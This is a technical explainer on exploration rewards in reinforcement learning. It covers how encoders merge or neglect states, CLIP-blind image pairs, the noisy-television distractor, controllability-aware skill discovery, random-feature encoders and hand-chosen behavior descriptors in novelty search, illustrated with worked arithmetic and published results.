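$$\log\frac{1}{\sigma_{max}(O^{\circ -1})} \le H(S) - H(X) \le \log \sigma_{max}(O)$$

Here σ_max is the largest singular value, which measures how far a matrix can stretch a vector, and O^{∘−1} replaces every entry of O with its reciprocal. The upper bound has a sensible form, because σ_max(O) grows as more states produce the same observation, but the bound as printed is too small. If n states all produce the same observation, σ_max(O) is √n and the bound on the gap is ½ log n, but an agent spread evenly over those states has a gap of log n. For a deterministic encoder, the hidden part is at most log m, where m is the largest number of states that share an embedding. In the room without the screen, m is 2, so the hidden part is at most 1 bit.

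Zamboni and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds with 16 runs per setting. When observations had little noise, an agent that maximized observation entropy did nearly as well as an ideal agent that could see the true states. With noisier observations on the same grid, its observations were still varied, but the states it visited were much less varied than the ideal agent's. In a third world, one block of states had almost random observations and another had nearly deterministic ones. Subtracting a penalty for unreliable observations made the agent visit the reliable block more often and narrowed the gap. Computing that penalty requires knowing the observation function O.

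### Beliefs about hidden states

Those failures came from noise. The companion paper, *How to Explore with Belief* (2024), also includes exact merging, where different positions produce the same observation. One of its worlds is a 6 × 6 grid with four identical rooms, and the agent observes only which room it is in. Its observations carry at most 2 of the 5.17 bits of position, and it can reach that maximum by dividing its time equally among four cells, one in each room. In a harder version, the agent observes only whether it is in the left or right half of the grid.

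An agent with a memory can infer more about its state than it could from its current observation alone. If it has just entered room 2 by the door and moved right, it has a fair idea of which cell it is in, even though it still observes only "room 2". Zamboni and colleagues represent this knowledge as a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. They sample a state from the belief at each step and reward the agent for the entropy of the sampled states.

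This gives the agent a new way to earn credit without exploring. When it loses track of its position, its belief becomes vague, and samples drawn from that belief vary more. If the belief is spread evenly over the nine cells of a room, the agent gets credit for visiting all nine while standing in one. The paper calls this the hallucination problem and addresses it by subtracting a multiple of the belief's entropy at each step, which gives the agent a reason to find out where it is.

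In the experiments, the unpenalized agents hallucinated severely. The penalty reduced hallucination and led to faster learning or better final coverage of true states. In the harder worlds, both belief-based rewards were robust to worsening observations, while plain observation entropy was not.

The method requires a list of possible states and a sufficiently accurate way to update beliefs about them. If the list contains 100 cells but no drawer, the beliefs cannot include an open drawer. *Probing in the Dark*, an ICLR 2026 paper, does not use such a list. It trains a model to summarize the agent's history well enough to predict future observations, and rewards entropy in that summary. The paper reports higher entropy over true states than existing methods achieve. Still, a summary that only has to predict observations can leave out anything that never affects them. If the observations are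 positions and the drawer never gets in the agent's way, the summary can predict them perfectly without representing the drawer.

### Exact and near merging

So far the merged states have had identical embeddings. A neural network with continuous output more often gives two situations embeddings that are close but not identical, and whether the agent can detect the difference then depends on the rest of the system.

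Suppose the encoder outputs row, column and drawer state, with adjacent cells 1 apart but the drawer's two states only 0.01 apart. An agent that counts stored points within 0.1 of the current one treats open and closed as the same, as if the encoder had left out the drawer. With nearest-neighbor distances, opening the drawer scores at most a hundredth as much as stepping into an unvisited cell. If camera noise shifts the drawer coordinate by about 0.05 from frame to frame, a single frame hardly reveals whether the drawer is open. Averaging 100 frames would reduce the noise to 0.005 and make the difference fairly clear, but a novelty score is usually computed from one frame at a time.

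Someone who knows about a near merge can correct it by stretching the neglected coordinate, tightening the threshold or averaging out the noise. An exact merge leaves no difference in the embedding to stretch, so only a different encoder or other information, such as the agent's history, can help.

Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, give an example of a near merge. They studied CLIP, a widely used pair of networks trained to embed web images near their captions in a shared space. They collected about 500 photographs of real objects in 16 categories, such as dogs and cars, and about 700 images of look-alikes, such as toys, statues and drawings. When they used CLIP to search a large image collection for only real objects or only look-alikes, the results often included both.

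The difference is nonetheless present in the image embeddings. For each of 15 categories, Cohen and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of real objects from that of look-alikes, then averaged the differences to get a single direction. They scored each image in the remaining category by how far its embedding pointed in this direction, which separated real objects from look-alikes with about 88% accuracy. Always guessing "look-alike" would get about 58%, and the 88% is slightly inflated because it uses the best of several cut-offs. An agent that had seen many real dogs would probably still earn little reward for its first toy dog, because a novelty score based on overall distance combines this direction with hundreds of others.

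### Image pairs that CLIP barely separates

Tong, Liu and colleagues, in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), searched for near merges systematically. They compared images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They searched two large image collections for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, the encoder trained without captions. They call these *CLIP-blind pairs*.

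With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the two images in such a pair are at most 0.32 apart in CLIP and at least 0.89 apart in DINOv2. A nearest-neighbor reward would therefore treat the second image as a near-repeat of the first with CLIP and as something quite different with DINOv2. The two encoders' similarities have no common scale, so the thresholds are better understood as a way to find candidates than as a measure of blindness.

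The researchers then looked at the pairs and wrote 300 questions about the differences between the images, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. GPT-4, a language model, sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, and the researchers built a second test with 15 pairs for each pattern. An encoder passes a pair if it matches both images to the right descriptions. Guessing separately for each image would pass 25% of the pairs.

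The table compares the original CLIP with two later encoders of the same general type, SigLIP and DFN. All figures are percentages of pairs passed.

| Visual pattern | CLIP ViT-L | SigLIP | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Presence of specific features | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| State and condition | 20.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Quantity and count | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
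| Position and relations | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Color and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 20.0 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| Text | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 13.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | 19.3 | 37.8 | 39.3 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data solved only the color and state patterns. The largest model they tested, with about 5 billion parameters, averaged 33.3%. The SigLIP model averaged more with less than a fifth as many parameters.

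An agent with one of these encoders might therefore get a moderate reward the first time a drawer's contents change color, but very little when an object turns around. This is an extrapolation, since none of these studies let an agent explore. But the encoder's blind spots do carry over to systems built on it. For two models that use CLIP to answer questions about images, accuracy across the nine patterns correlated with CLIP's own accuracy, with a coefficient above 0.7.

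*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained CLIP to resemble DINOv2, the encoder used to find the pairs. This raised the scores of three versions of CLIP by only 2 to 3 percentage points, leaving them far below human accuracy.

In *un2CLIP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) got further by using an image generator that takes a CLIP embedding as input. The generator can produce many different images from one embedding, and their differences from the original indicate what CLIP has discarded. Li and colleagues froze the generator and retrained CLIP so that its embeddings made the original image more probable. This reduces H(x | φ(x)), the hidden term of the entropy identity applied to images.

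The retrained CLIP ViT-L averaged 32.6%, up from 19.3%, while two competing methods reached 25.9% and 31.9%. All three scored below the unmodified SigLIP in the table. un2CLIP's score on orientation fell from 13.3% to zero, but with 15 pairs in that category, this is a drop of two pairs.

Newer encoders also train differently from the start. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how SigLIP 2 adds the task of predicting hidden parts of an image, and how AIMv2 learns to generate image patches along with text. Both changes ought to preserve more visual detail, but higher scores on these pairs would only partly show how many blind spots they remove. The researchers chose the pairs because one specific CLIP model confused them. Another encoder will do better on them partly because it has different blind spots, which nobody chose pairs to test.

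Another weakness of the scores is that an encoder can fail a pair even if its image embeddings are fine, because the test also requires matching images to text. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, separated the image embeddings from the matching step using artificial scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. They asked CLIP to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. Its accuracy on three datasets was 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance.

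They also trained simple linear classifiers to read an object's attribute from the image embedding. These scored 0.95 to 0.99 on combinations that were not in the training data, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 for chance, so the image embedding did encode which object was red. The failure came from comparing it with the text, and applying a linear transformation to the text embeddings improved the matching considerably.

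The same encoder can therefore miss a kind of novelty in one use and detect it in another. A score that compares images with captions would miss the swap, while a score based on image embeddings alone might detect it, depending on how far the swap moves the embedding. The classifiers don't measure that distance, because they can use a direction that barely affects it. Koishigarina and colleagues also tested only which attribute belongs to which object, so their result doesn't show that CLIP's image embeddings capture orientation or counting. The original CLIP-blind pairs are close together even when only their image embeddings are compared.

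### Why blind spots last

A blind spot can persist when the encoder learns from the agent's own experience. The agent gets no reward for opening the drawer, so it rarely does, and few training frames show an open drawer. If one frame in a thousand does, ignoring the drawer affects the encoder's errors on only a thousandth of its data. Training is therefore unlikely to teach the encoder the distinction, so opening the drawer still earns no reward and the agent keeps collecting similar data. Even with plenty of data, some training objectives would not capture the distinction, such as inverse dynamics when it doesn't help identify the agent's actions, or language-based objectives when the captions never mention it.

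Even a fixed encoder can keep an agent from discovering something if it fails to represent a step that leads there. Suppose an agent acting at random opens a drawer on one visit in 100, and then takes a key from it one time in 100. It gets the key about once in 10,000 visits. If the encoder registered the open drawer, opening it could earn a novelty reward. The agent could then learn to open the drawer reliably, and would need only about 100 more visits to find the key by chance.

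If the key opens a door to new cells, even a position-only encoder registers those cells, and the learning algorithm may trace the resulting reward back to the drawer. Extrinsic reward can also be traced back this way. In both cases, the hidden event must eventually cause something visible, and the agent must get that far by accident at least a few times.

The agent cannot find its blind spot by examining its own embeddings more carefully. Its counters show 100 cells, all visited equally often, just as they would if there were no drawer and coverage were perfect. *InfoChess* (2026), about a board game in which players infer the position of a hidden king, makes a similar point about learning. A player trained only on partial observations would learn to predict them correctly, but need not learn the right probabilities for where the king is. The paper also notes that converting beliefs about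 the king into predictions of observations can reduce the detectable error but not increase it.

Finding a blind spot therefore takes information from outside the embedding. Tong and colleagues used a second encoder and then human judgement. Zamboni and colleagues could evaluate their agents on true state entropy because they had built the worlds. Li and colleagues used an image generator to compare embeddings with the original pixels. Each source has limits. Tong and colleagues' collection would have missed any pair of images that CLIP and DINOv2 both confuse, and comparing raw pixels flags every change of lighting as well as the open drawer.

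A reference must also specify which differences matter. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a criterion based on decision-making. It constructs pairs of hidden states with identical observation histories and shows that confusing them does not necessarily cause a loss. Loss is unavoidable when the states require conflicting actions. By that criterion, merging the screen's patterns is harmless for an agent fetching a key, but merging the open and closed drawer is not. The criterion does not apply to an agent without a task, because such an agent has no best action in either case.

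## Features that earn novelty reward without discovery

An agent can also neglect a drawer that its encoder represents if something else moves the embedding much further. Suppose the screen in the room now keeps its pattern until the agent presses a button, which brings up one of the 1,000 patterns at random. Changing the pattern moves the embedding by 10, and opening the drawer moves it by 1 in a separate direction.

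Let the novelty score be the distance to the nearest stored embedding, and let memory hold only frames with the drawer closed. Opening the drawer in front of a familiar pattern scores 1. Bringing up a new pattern with the drawer closed scores 10. Doing both scores

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$$

The drawer adds 1 to the novelty reward by itself but only 0.05 when the pattern is also new. In general, a small change d on top of a large change D adds about d²/(2D).

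A learning algorithm could easily miss a difference of 0.05. If the distances between patterns vary with a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about 3,200 new patterns with the drawer open, and as many with it closed, before the difference reaches two standard errors. But there are only 1,000 patterns, and the open drawer stops being new long before the agent could see enough of them. Each new pattern earns the agent a reward of about 10, so it learns to press the button.

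Squared prediction error, by contrast, counts the drawer's change in full, because squared errors add. If the forward model misses both changes completely, the squared error is 101, compared with 100 for the screen alone. But the screen now contributes 100 times as much as the drawer.

### Scale, redundancy and variety

The screen's distance of 10 may come from a single coordinate with a larger range than the drawer's, or from many redundant coordinates. If 100 coordinates respond to the screen and each moves by 1, the distance is √100 = 10, although none moves further than the drawer's coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation can correct the difference in scale, but all 100 coordinates still count toward the distance.

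Variety gives the screen an advantage even when a single change of pattern counts no more than a single change of the drawer. Suppose an agent with the count reward 1/√n spreads T steps evenly over m embeddings. Each embedding pays a total of slightly under 2√(T/m), so the whole run pays slightly under

$$m \cdot 2\sqrt{T/m} = 2\sqrt{mT}$$

Over 100,000 steps, cycling through 1,000 patterns earns about 18,600, while alternating between an open and a closed drawer earns about 890.

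The elliptical bonus is less vulnerable to all three. If the screen's embeddings vary in d independent directions, their average bonus after n frames is about d/n, whatever their scale. A hundred exact copies of one coordinate count as one direction, and the bonus for new patterns in the same directions keeps shrinking. With d = 100 and 10,000 past frames, another pattern earns about 0.01. The first opening of the drawer earns about 1 if λ = 1 and nothing has moved the embedding in the drawer's direction before. Camera noise weakens this advantage. If it has shifted the drawer coordinate by about 0.05 in every frame, the record in that direction has grown to 1 + 10,000 × 0.05² = 26, and the first opening earns about 0.04.

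### Random patterns and merely numerous ones

With a prediction-error reward, it matters whether the patterns are unpredictable or just numerous. A forward model minimizes its expected squared error on a random screen by predicting the average of all the patterns. That error is then half the average squared distance between two random patterns, or about 50 here, and more training can't reduce it. Burda and colleagues define the reward more generally as the negative log-probability of what happens next. Under that definition, the expected reward with a perfect model equals the entropy of the transition, which is about 10 bits for each press of the button and zero for a drawer that always opens when pulled.

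They add that predictable events can also cause this when a poor learning algorithm, an underpowered model or an incomplete view of the state makes them look random to the agent.

Novelty rewards based on counts or neighbor distances depend on how many distinct embeddings a screen can produce, not on how predictable they are. A screen that shows its patterns in a fixed order therefore produces as much reward as one that shows them at random.

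| What the screen shows | Visit counts and neighbor distances | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patterns in a fixed order | High until the agent has seen them all, then falling | Falls to zero once the model learns the order |
| 1,000 patterns at random | High until the agent has seen them all, then falling | Stays high |
| Fresh noise at every step | Stays high | Stays high |

A finite supply can still outlast any training run. Twenty lights that switch on and off independently have over a million combinations.

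Random network distillation is similar to count-based methods in this respect. Its target depends only on the current observation, so the order of the patterns doesn't matter, but a large supply of unfamiliar patterns keeps its error high.

### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues had not seen randomness trap their agents in games, so they built a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms to test whether it could. The agent could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With the task reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With an added prediction-error reward, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

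They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tested two embeddings, inverse dynamics features and the output of a network with fixed random weights. The television drastically slowed learning with both, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently. The experiment measured task reward, not time spent changing channels, so it shows that the television slowed learning more clearly than it shows that the agent changed channels to collect novelty reward. An agent without a task reward would have even less reason to leave the television.

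Training on inverse dynamics encourages an encoder to represent a television if the agent can change the channel. Inverse dynamics features are supposed to filter out whatever the agent can't affect. If a screen changes by itself, its pictures carry no information about the agent's action, so the encoder can ignore them. But when the agent changes the channel, the effect appears only on the television. To recognize that action, the network has to detect that two successive pictures differ, and because it embeds each frame separately, the two pictures need different embeddings.

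In *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Kim (2024) compared their method, TeCLE, with random network distillation and with the method of Pathak and colleagues, which computes prediction error on inverse dynamics features. They tested all three in Minigrid, a set of small grid-world tasks, with noise that appeared when the agent chose one particular action. In DoorKey, where the agent has to unlock a door, only TeCLE learned the task when the noise was present. However, the method of Pathak and colleagues had also failed the smaller version of DoorKey without the noise. Random network distillation had solved that version, so its failure is better evidence that the noise trapped the agent.

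TeCLE also uses inverse dynamics features, but its reward is the size of an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The autoencoder compresses the embedding of the new observation together with the action, then tries to reconstruct the embedding. It doesn't have to predict which picture will appear, so a random change need not cause an error if the picture is familiar. An endless supply of new pictures could still cause errors and so earn reward.

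Oh and colleagues also varied how the random numbers inside the autoencoder were correlated over time. In the smaller DoorKey with noise, the normalized score ranged from 0.32 to 0.70 across five settings. In a harder task, crossing a room with lava, all five settings scored zero with noise, while three had scored between 0.43 and 0.72 without it. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but TeCLE clearly doesn't make an agent immune to noise.

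### Giving more weight to what rarely changes

A distractor need not be random and can be part of the agent's own body. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn a range of behaviors without a task. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a random vector z, called a skill, and learns to behave differently for different values of z. One test environment was FetchPush, a simulated robot arm at a table with an object on it. The agent received numbers such as positions and joint angles instead of camera images.

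Three earlier methods, LSD, DIAYN and DADS, moved the arm in many ways but did not learn to move the object. LSD rewards distance traveled in the state space, so moving the arm around is an easy way to score well. DIAYN and DADS reward mutual information between skills and states, which is high when the states reveal which skill the agent is using. Arm positions alone were enough to tell the skills apart, so the agent could earn this reward without moving the object. Scale can't explain the failure of DIAYN and DADS, because mutual information doesn't change under any invertible change of coordinates.

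Park and colleagues' own method, Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD), did learn to push the object in various directions. It fits a Gaussian to the next state s′, given the current state s, with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), and defines the distance

$$d(s,s') = (s'-\mu(s))^{\top}\,\Sigma(s)^{-1}\,(s'-\mu(s))$$

This distance is large for changes that the agent's current skills rarely produce. In practice, Σ is diagonal, so the formula divides each coordinate's squared deviation by that coordinate's variance.

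In the room, suppose the agent presses the button so often that the screen coordinate has a standard deviation of 10. A change of 10 from the expected value then scores 10²/10² = 1. If the drawer changes with probability p, its variance is p(1−p) and a change deviates from the mean by 1−p, so it scores

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At p = 0.01, the drawer scores 99, so it now outweighs the screen. If the agent learns to move the drawer on half of all steps, the score drops to 1 and the agent has an incentive to explore elsewhere.

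The distance is not itself the reward. CSD learns a map φ from states to the space of skills, with the constraint that φ can't move further in one step than the distance allows:

$$r = (\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top} z, \qquad \lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert \le d(s,s')$$

The undiscounted rewards over an episode add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))ᵀz, where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. Moving something back and forth therefore earns nothing in total. The constraint also applies to every intermediate step, so a rare jump earns little reward if the agent could have made it as a series of easy steps.

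Park and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated kitchen. With 16 skills, CSD learned an average of 10 of the 13 tasks, such as opening the microwave, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and none for DADS. The distance CSD assigned to moving the sliding cabinet door was large early in training and fell once the agent could move it. The agent then went on to other objects.

A designer can also set the weights by hand. With skill rewards computed from the object's coordinates alone, the best of the earlier methods did about as well on most Fetch tasks as CSD did with the full state. But this requires someone to know that the object matters, and it doesn't determine what the agent does with the object. In a pick-and-place environment, LSD with this help learned to pick the object up in only three of eight runs and mostly threw it away, while CSD with the same help picked it up in all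 eight.

Despite its name, CSD measures rarity rather than control, so it would boost a rarely flickering light as much as a rarely opened drawer, just as dividing by the standard deviation does. The skill vector z offers some protection, because a flicker unrelated to z is as likely to lower the reward as to raise it. With the button, however, the agent could keep pressing until a pattern's embedding pointed in the direction of z, and then stop. Park and colleagues did not test CSD with such distractors or on camera images.

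### What rescaling costs

Park and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler way to get the same effect with LSD, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. One version used standard deviations from randomly generated trajectories, and the other used a running estimate of how much each coordinate changed from step to step. Neither learned to move the object in the Fetch tasks. Both versions use the same weight for a coordinate in every state, while CSD predicts the usual change from the current state and weights only the deviation from it.

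Rescaling also magnifies coordinates that contain only noise. Suppose an embedding has 100 coordinates. One records whether the drawer is open, as 0 or 1, and the other 99 carry independent camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Before rescaling, two frames of the same scene are typically √(99 × 2 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.14 apart. If the drawer has opened between them, they are about 1.01 apart, about seven times as far.

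After rescaling, every noise coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, so two frames of the same scene are typically √198 ≈ 14.1 apart. If the drawer is open in 1% of frames, opening it moves its coordinate by about 10, and the distance becomes √(198 + 101) ≈ 17.3. This is an increase of 23%, whereas before rescaling, opening the drawer multiplied the distance by seven. If the drawer is open half the time, the increase is only 1%.

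Noise of this kind affects every frame equally, so it doesn't attract the agent to any particular place as a television does, but it makes real differences harder to detect. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods by adding Gaussian noise while simulated walking robots learned skills without a task, then removing the noise and training the robots briefly on eight tasks. CIC, which rewards entropy, kept an average of 72% of its usual score. The paper's own method, SD3, which uses a bonus similar to a visit count, kept 86%.

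Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the bonus, since even a little noise can change an entropy estimate considerably. But SD3 also rewards skills for visiting different regions and uses a different network to estimate densities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the bonus's effect.

### Features that persist over time

An opened drawer usually stays open, while noise changes from one frame to the next. An encoder can use this difference to separate lasting changes from noise. In *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Ermolov and Sebe (2020) trained an encoder to give similar embeddings to frames close together in time. To keep it from giving every frame the same embedding, they also required its 32 outputs to be uncorrelated and to each have a variance of 1.

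With the variance fixed, the expected squared difference between an output's values on nearby frames is 2(1−ρ), where ρ is the correlation between those values. This loss might be 0.02 for an output that follows the agent's position (ρ = 0.99), but it is 2 for one that follows a pattern redrawn at random every frame (ρ = 0). Training therefore favors position. But all 32 outputs have to vary, so if the observations contain too few slowly changing features, noise can fill the remaining outputs, where it counts as much as any other feature.

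Ermolov and Sebe argue, as a thought experiment, that random television pictures would all end up near the same average embedding, where the forward model could easily predict them. Their experiments measured performance in Atari games, where their agent scored 2,276 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 387 for the best of five earlier methods. That result is good evidence for the method as a whole but little evidence for the claim about televisions.

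Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, tested their method, C-TeC, in a noisy environment. C-TeC learns features for recognizing which states will follow a given state and action, and rewards the agent when the future is hard to predict from those features. Noise redrawn at each step doesn't help with the recognition task, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent it. On a 256 × 256 grid with a region of random colors, the agent covered every cell. The paper reports no other method's coverage of the noisy grid, so it isn't clear how likely the region was to trap an agent.

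Features that help prediction can be irrelevant to exploration. Ermolov and Sebe plotted embeddings from another method that learns to recognize the next frame and found that it had focused on repetitive animations in Montezuma's Revenge. These animations help identify the next frame, even if the agent gains nothing from watching them.

A television with a channel button is harder for temporal features to exclude than fresh noise. If the picture stays until the agent presses the button, and the agent presses it once in 100 steps, the picture has a correlation of about 0.99 from one step to the next. The picture is as persistent as the agent's position and as useful for predicting the near future, so training an encoder on either principle favors representing it. Pressing the button at every step would reduce the correlation to zero. An encoder that keeps training might therefore stop representing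 the picture once the agent starts pressing the button repeatedly for novelty reward, and represent it again after the agent has moved on.

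## Pixels, chosen coordinates and random networks

An encoder that stays fixed while an agent explores cannot start representing a television, drop it and pick it up again later. It also cannot learn that the television is unimportant. Such encoders usually pass on the raw pixels, output coordinates that a person chose, or run the image through an untrained neural network with random weights.

### Stable, compact and sufficient

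Burda and colleagues proposed three criteria for an encoder that feeds a prediction-error reward. The embedding should be *compact*, with few dimensions and no irrelevant detail, so that a forward model can learn to predict it. It should be *sufficient*, containing all the important information. The encoder should be *stable*, always giving the same observation the same embedding. A novelty reward already has to change during training, because it must shrink as things become familiar. Training the encoder at the same time adds a second source of change, which makes the reward harder to learn from.

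They compared two fixed encoders, pixels and random features, with two trained ones, inverse dynamics features and a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is a network that learns to compress each image into a short vector from which it can roughly rebuild the image. The table gives their assessment of each encoder.

| | Pixels | Random features | Inverse dynamics features | VAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
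| Stable | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Compact | No | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |

No encoder clearly meets all three criteria. A designer can give a random network as few outputs as they like, but random weights have no particular tendency to drop what is irrelevant or keep what is important. "Irrelevant" and "important" are also hard to define for an agent without a task. Whether a sufficient encoder for the room has to represent the screen depends on what somebody wants from the agent, which the criteria don't specify.

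### Fifty-four environments without a task

To see which trade-off works best, Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robotics tasks, two 3D mazes and a version of Pong in which curious agents played both sides. Each frame was an 84 × 84 grayscale image, or 7,056 numbers. The encoders took four frames at a time and output 512 numbers.

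The agents also got no signal when an episode ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, dying is an ordinary transition back to the start of the game. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

The researchers used game scores to evaluate the agents but not to train them. They compared all four encoders on eight Atari games and Mario. Pixels did badly in every game. VAE features were somewhat unstable and did no better than random or inverse dynamics features, so the researchers tested only random and inverse dynamics features on the full set of 48 games. Agents with inverse dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of those games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse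 dynamics features did better than random features in 55%.

That last figure is about 26 of 48 games, and 48 flips of a fair coin would give at least 26 heads about a third of the time. The overall comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer either encoder for Atari, though both are clearly better than pixels.

Burda and colleagues warn that game score is only a proxy for exploration. In ordinary Pong, episodes kept getting longer after the score levelled off, because the agent was keeping the ball in play instead of winning points. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could score worse than a random one, either because points had little to do with exploring or because the agent explored poorly. When an agent scores higher with one encoder than with another, it may have explored more of the game, or the encoder may just happen to reward behavior that earns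 points.

Some of the evidence measures exploration more directly. An agent using random features, with 2,048 copies of Mario running in parallel, reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The score is uninformative in the Pong game with two curious players, but their rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

### What a random network keeps

It may seem surprising that an untrained network is any use here. The simplest case is a single linear layer, which multiplies an image by a random matrix R with k rows. If the entries of R are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/k, and d is the difference between two images, then

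$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert R d\rVert^2 = \lVert d\rVert^2$$

With Gaussian entries, the squared length typically differs from this value by a fraction √(2/k). For k = 512 that is about 6%, or 3% for the distance itself. The distance between two embeddings is therefore nearly the same as the distance between the two images, even though an embedding has far fewer numbers than an image. Burda and colleagues used convolutional networks with several layers, so this is only a first approximation for their encoders.

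Random features seem to give an agent the most reward for whatever changes many pixels by a lot. Suppose a camera takes 84 × 84 images of a room. A new pattern on a screen changes 900 pixels, and opening a drawer changes 36 pixels by the same amount each. The distances between the images before and after each change are in the ratio √900 to √36, or 5 to 1, and a random projection keeps that ratio almost exactly. Opening the drawer still changes the embedding, but in squared error it counts for one twenty-fifth as much as the new pattern.

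Burda and colleagues suggest that random features worked so much better than pixels because pixel errors may consist largely of irrelevant detail and because a good forward model is hard to learn in pixel space. A linear projection preserves the length of a prediction error, so it would not by itself stop irrelevant detail from dominating the reward. If random features act roughly like a linear projection, the second explanation matters more, and the gain comes mostly from giving the forward model 512 stable numbers to predict instead of thousands of pixels.

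Atari frames suit random features because they show a few objects against a plain background, and much of what moves affects the game. Burda and colleagues take the success of random features as a hint that these games are less visually complex than people had thought. They expect trained features to do better in more complex scenes, as they do in image classification. For example, a random network cannot ignore a change in lighting, which can alter many pixels.

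Their transfer experiments in Mario may show an early form of this failure. They trained agents on Level 1-1 with only the curiosity reward, then continued training on another level and compared the result with starting from scratch. Prior training helped with both encoders on Level 1-2, which has different enemies and a different layout but the same overall color statistics as Level 1-1. On Level 1-3, which switches from day to night, prior training helped less with inverse dynamics features and didn't help with random features.

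A plausible explanation is that a dark sky changes nearly every pixel, so a random network gives night frames embeddings unlike any the forward model was trained on. An inverse dynamics encoder is less likely to represent the sky, because the agent can't affect it. But the evidence comes from one change of scenery in one game, and Burda and colleagues call for more analysis before concluding that trained features generalize better.

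Researchers still use random networks. *CIG* (2026), which proposes a new exploration bonus, includes random network distillation among its baselines. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 1,024 random features to compute a bonus called RFIG. Over 32 runs in mazes and miniature Atari games, agents trained with this bonus outperformed agents trained with the same algorithm without it. In the mathematics experiment with Qwen3-1.7B in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, random network distillation had the highest average, 48.9, slightly ahead of the elliptical bonus. The experiment compared whole novelty scores, not just their features, so the random features may not explain the difference.

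### A maze robot described by where it stops

A designer who knows what matters can write down the embedding by hand, without using an image. Lehman and Stanley (2011) did this in *Abandoning Objectives* for novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm. Evolutionary algorithms repeatedly copy and vary the highest-scoring candidates in a population. Novelty search scores candidates on how unusual they are instead of how well they perform a task. The candidates in this study were small neural networks, each steering a simulated robot through a maze for a fixed time.

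Here the embedding describes a whole run, and researchers in this field call it a *behavior descriptor*. Lehman and Stanley used the nearest-neighbor score, with the current population and an archive of earlier unusual runs as the memory. For the maze, the usual descriptor is the two coordinates of the robot's final position.

The robot's final position leaves out its route, its speed and everything else it did on the way, which is much of the appeal of using it. In the 100-cell room, there are 4²⁰ ways to take 20 steps in four directions, or about a trillion, but they end in at most 100 cells. Lehman and Stanley argue that merging many behaviours into one in this way keeps a search for novelty from becoming an endless enumeration. Once the search has visited the cells that are easy to reach, a candidate can score well only by ending somewhere harder to reach.

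Their mazes had dead ends near the goal. A search that rewards closeness to the goal gets stuck in them, because leaving a dead end means moving away from the goal. Novelty search found the goal in significantly fewer evaluations. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later reran novelty search on the same two mazes and solved the medium maze in 49 of 50 runs and the hard one in 48. On two mazes it describes as very hard and extremely hard, the best settings succeeded in 39 and 24 runs.

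Lehman and Stanley also tried descriptors with more dimensions and reported that their result held. *Agent Spaces* (2021), which puts their descriptors into formal notation, defines a richer one as the robot's position at N moments, which gives 2N numbers. Under this descriptor, a robot still gets credit for stopping somewhere new, but it also gets credit for taking a new route to a familiar place.

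More detail can lower performance in other tasks. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) evolved groups of robots that needed a charging station to survive. With a two-number descriptor closely tied to the task, novelty search found the same kinds of top solutions as ordinary evolution and a wider variety of others. Adding features, including the robots' average movement and their distance from the station, lowered its performance. The search could farm novelty on these hand-chosen coordinates by producing new combinations of features without a single robot surviving.

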